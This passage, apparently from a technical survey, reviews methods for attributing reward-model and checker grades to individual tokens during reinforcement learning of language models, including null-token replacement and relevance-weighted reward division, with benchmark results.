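Adding "tapestry" raises the score by 0.3 if the answer lacks "delve" and lowers it by 0.7 if "delve" is already there. Detecting this requires scoring all four versions of the answer, with neither word, with each word alone, and with both. Juzek and Ward's experiments changed several words at once, so they can't show what any one word contributed.

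Reber and colleagues found that the effect of removing a feature from answers that have it can differ substantially from the effect of adding it to answers that lack it. Removing a word from answers where the model chose it is the more relevant test of whether a grader rewards the model's habit. The result may also change during training. With the grader in the table, "tapestry" would earn extra reward while "delve" was rare and lose it once most answers contained "delve".

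### Replacing a token with a null token

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use one pass forwards and one backwards through a reward model to estimate how much each token contributes to the grade. Their grader is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They define the score of token i as

Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with eᵢ replaced by e₀).

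E is the list of embeddings for the text up to the end of the step, eᵢ is the token's embedding, and e₀ is the embedding of a null token that should carry no meaning. A positive score means the token raised the grade. The replacement is similar to masking tokens to test the model's own answer, but the outcome here is a grade.

The approximation is

Iᵢ ≈ gᵢ · (eᵢ − e₀),

where gᵢ is the rate at which the grade changes with each number in the token's embedding. Like OAR's gradient score, the approximation can be wrong for a change as large as replacing a token, and Wu and colleagues report no comparison with exact replacement.

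They tested the scores by using them to divide up the process reward while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 40.3%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary GRPO. The table shows averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 48.0% |
| With step scores, shared equally within each step | 50.6% |
| Divided by token scores, null token = end-of-turn marker | 50.3% |
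| Divided by token scores, null token = all zeros | 51.4% |
| Divided by token scores, null token = average of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Divided by token scores, null token = padding | 53.8% |

A poor choice of null token can remove the whole benefit of dividing the reward within steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end-of-turn marker does worst because it signals a complete response, which affects the grader's judgement. The zeros and the average are artificial inputs that the grader never saw in training.

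These gains provide little evidence about whether a token raises or lowers the grade, because the method, like OAR, uses only the size of the token's score. A version that also used the sign reached 52.6%, 1.2 points below the default.

### Relevance to one reward

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, address training with several automatic checkers at once. For a database query, one checker might look at the format and another at whether the query returns the right result. Each checker relies on some information, such as a reference query or an instruction in the prompt. The researchers give the model all of this information and compute its next-token probabilities along the answer it has already written. They then repeat this with one checker's information left out. A token's relevance to that checker's reward is

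q = √[JS(P, P′) / ln 2],

where P and P′ are the next-token distributions with and without the information. Half of the reward's advantage is then shared out in proportion to q and the other half equally.

If the model wrote ">= 30" where the reference query has "> 30", leaving out the reference changes the prediction most at ">=", so that token receives much of the penalty. In this case the method finds the token that made the answer fail, but it doesn't test this by altering the answer and grading it again. The score q measures how much the information changes what the model would write, not whether the token changed the grade.

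In the tool-calling experiments, where the model had to call a function with the right arguments, a token's relevance often didn't match its effect on the grade. Relevance to the correctness reward fell mostly on the reasoning before the call, which the checker doesn't read, so editing that reasoning while keeping the call would not change the grade. Function names received only about a fifth of the relevance that an equal division would give them, although a wrong name would lower the grade. In tests of instructions such as ending with a set phrase, about 30% of the relevance for satisfied instructions fell on the text that the checker reads, which made up about a tenth of the answer. The method therefore did better than equal division, but most of the relevance still fell elsewhere.

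The scores are still useful for training. On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with them reached an average accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 71.6% when the researchers shared each reward equally among the tokens. Accuracy fell to 71.0% when they shuffled the weights within each answer, so the positions of the weights matter. Because the checkers are programs, editing tokens and rerunning the checkers would take little compute and would show directly which tokens affect each grade.
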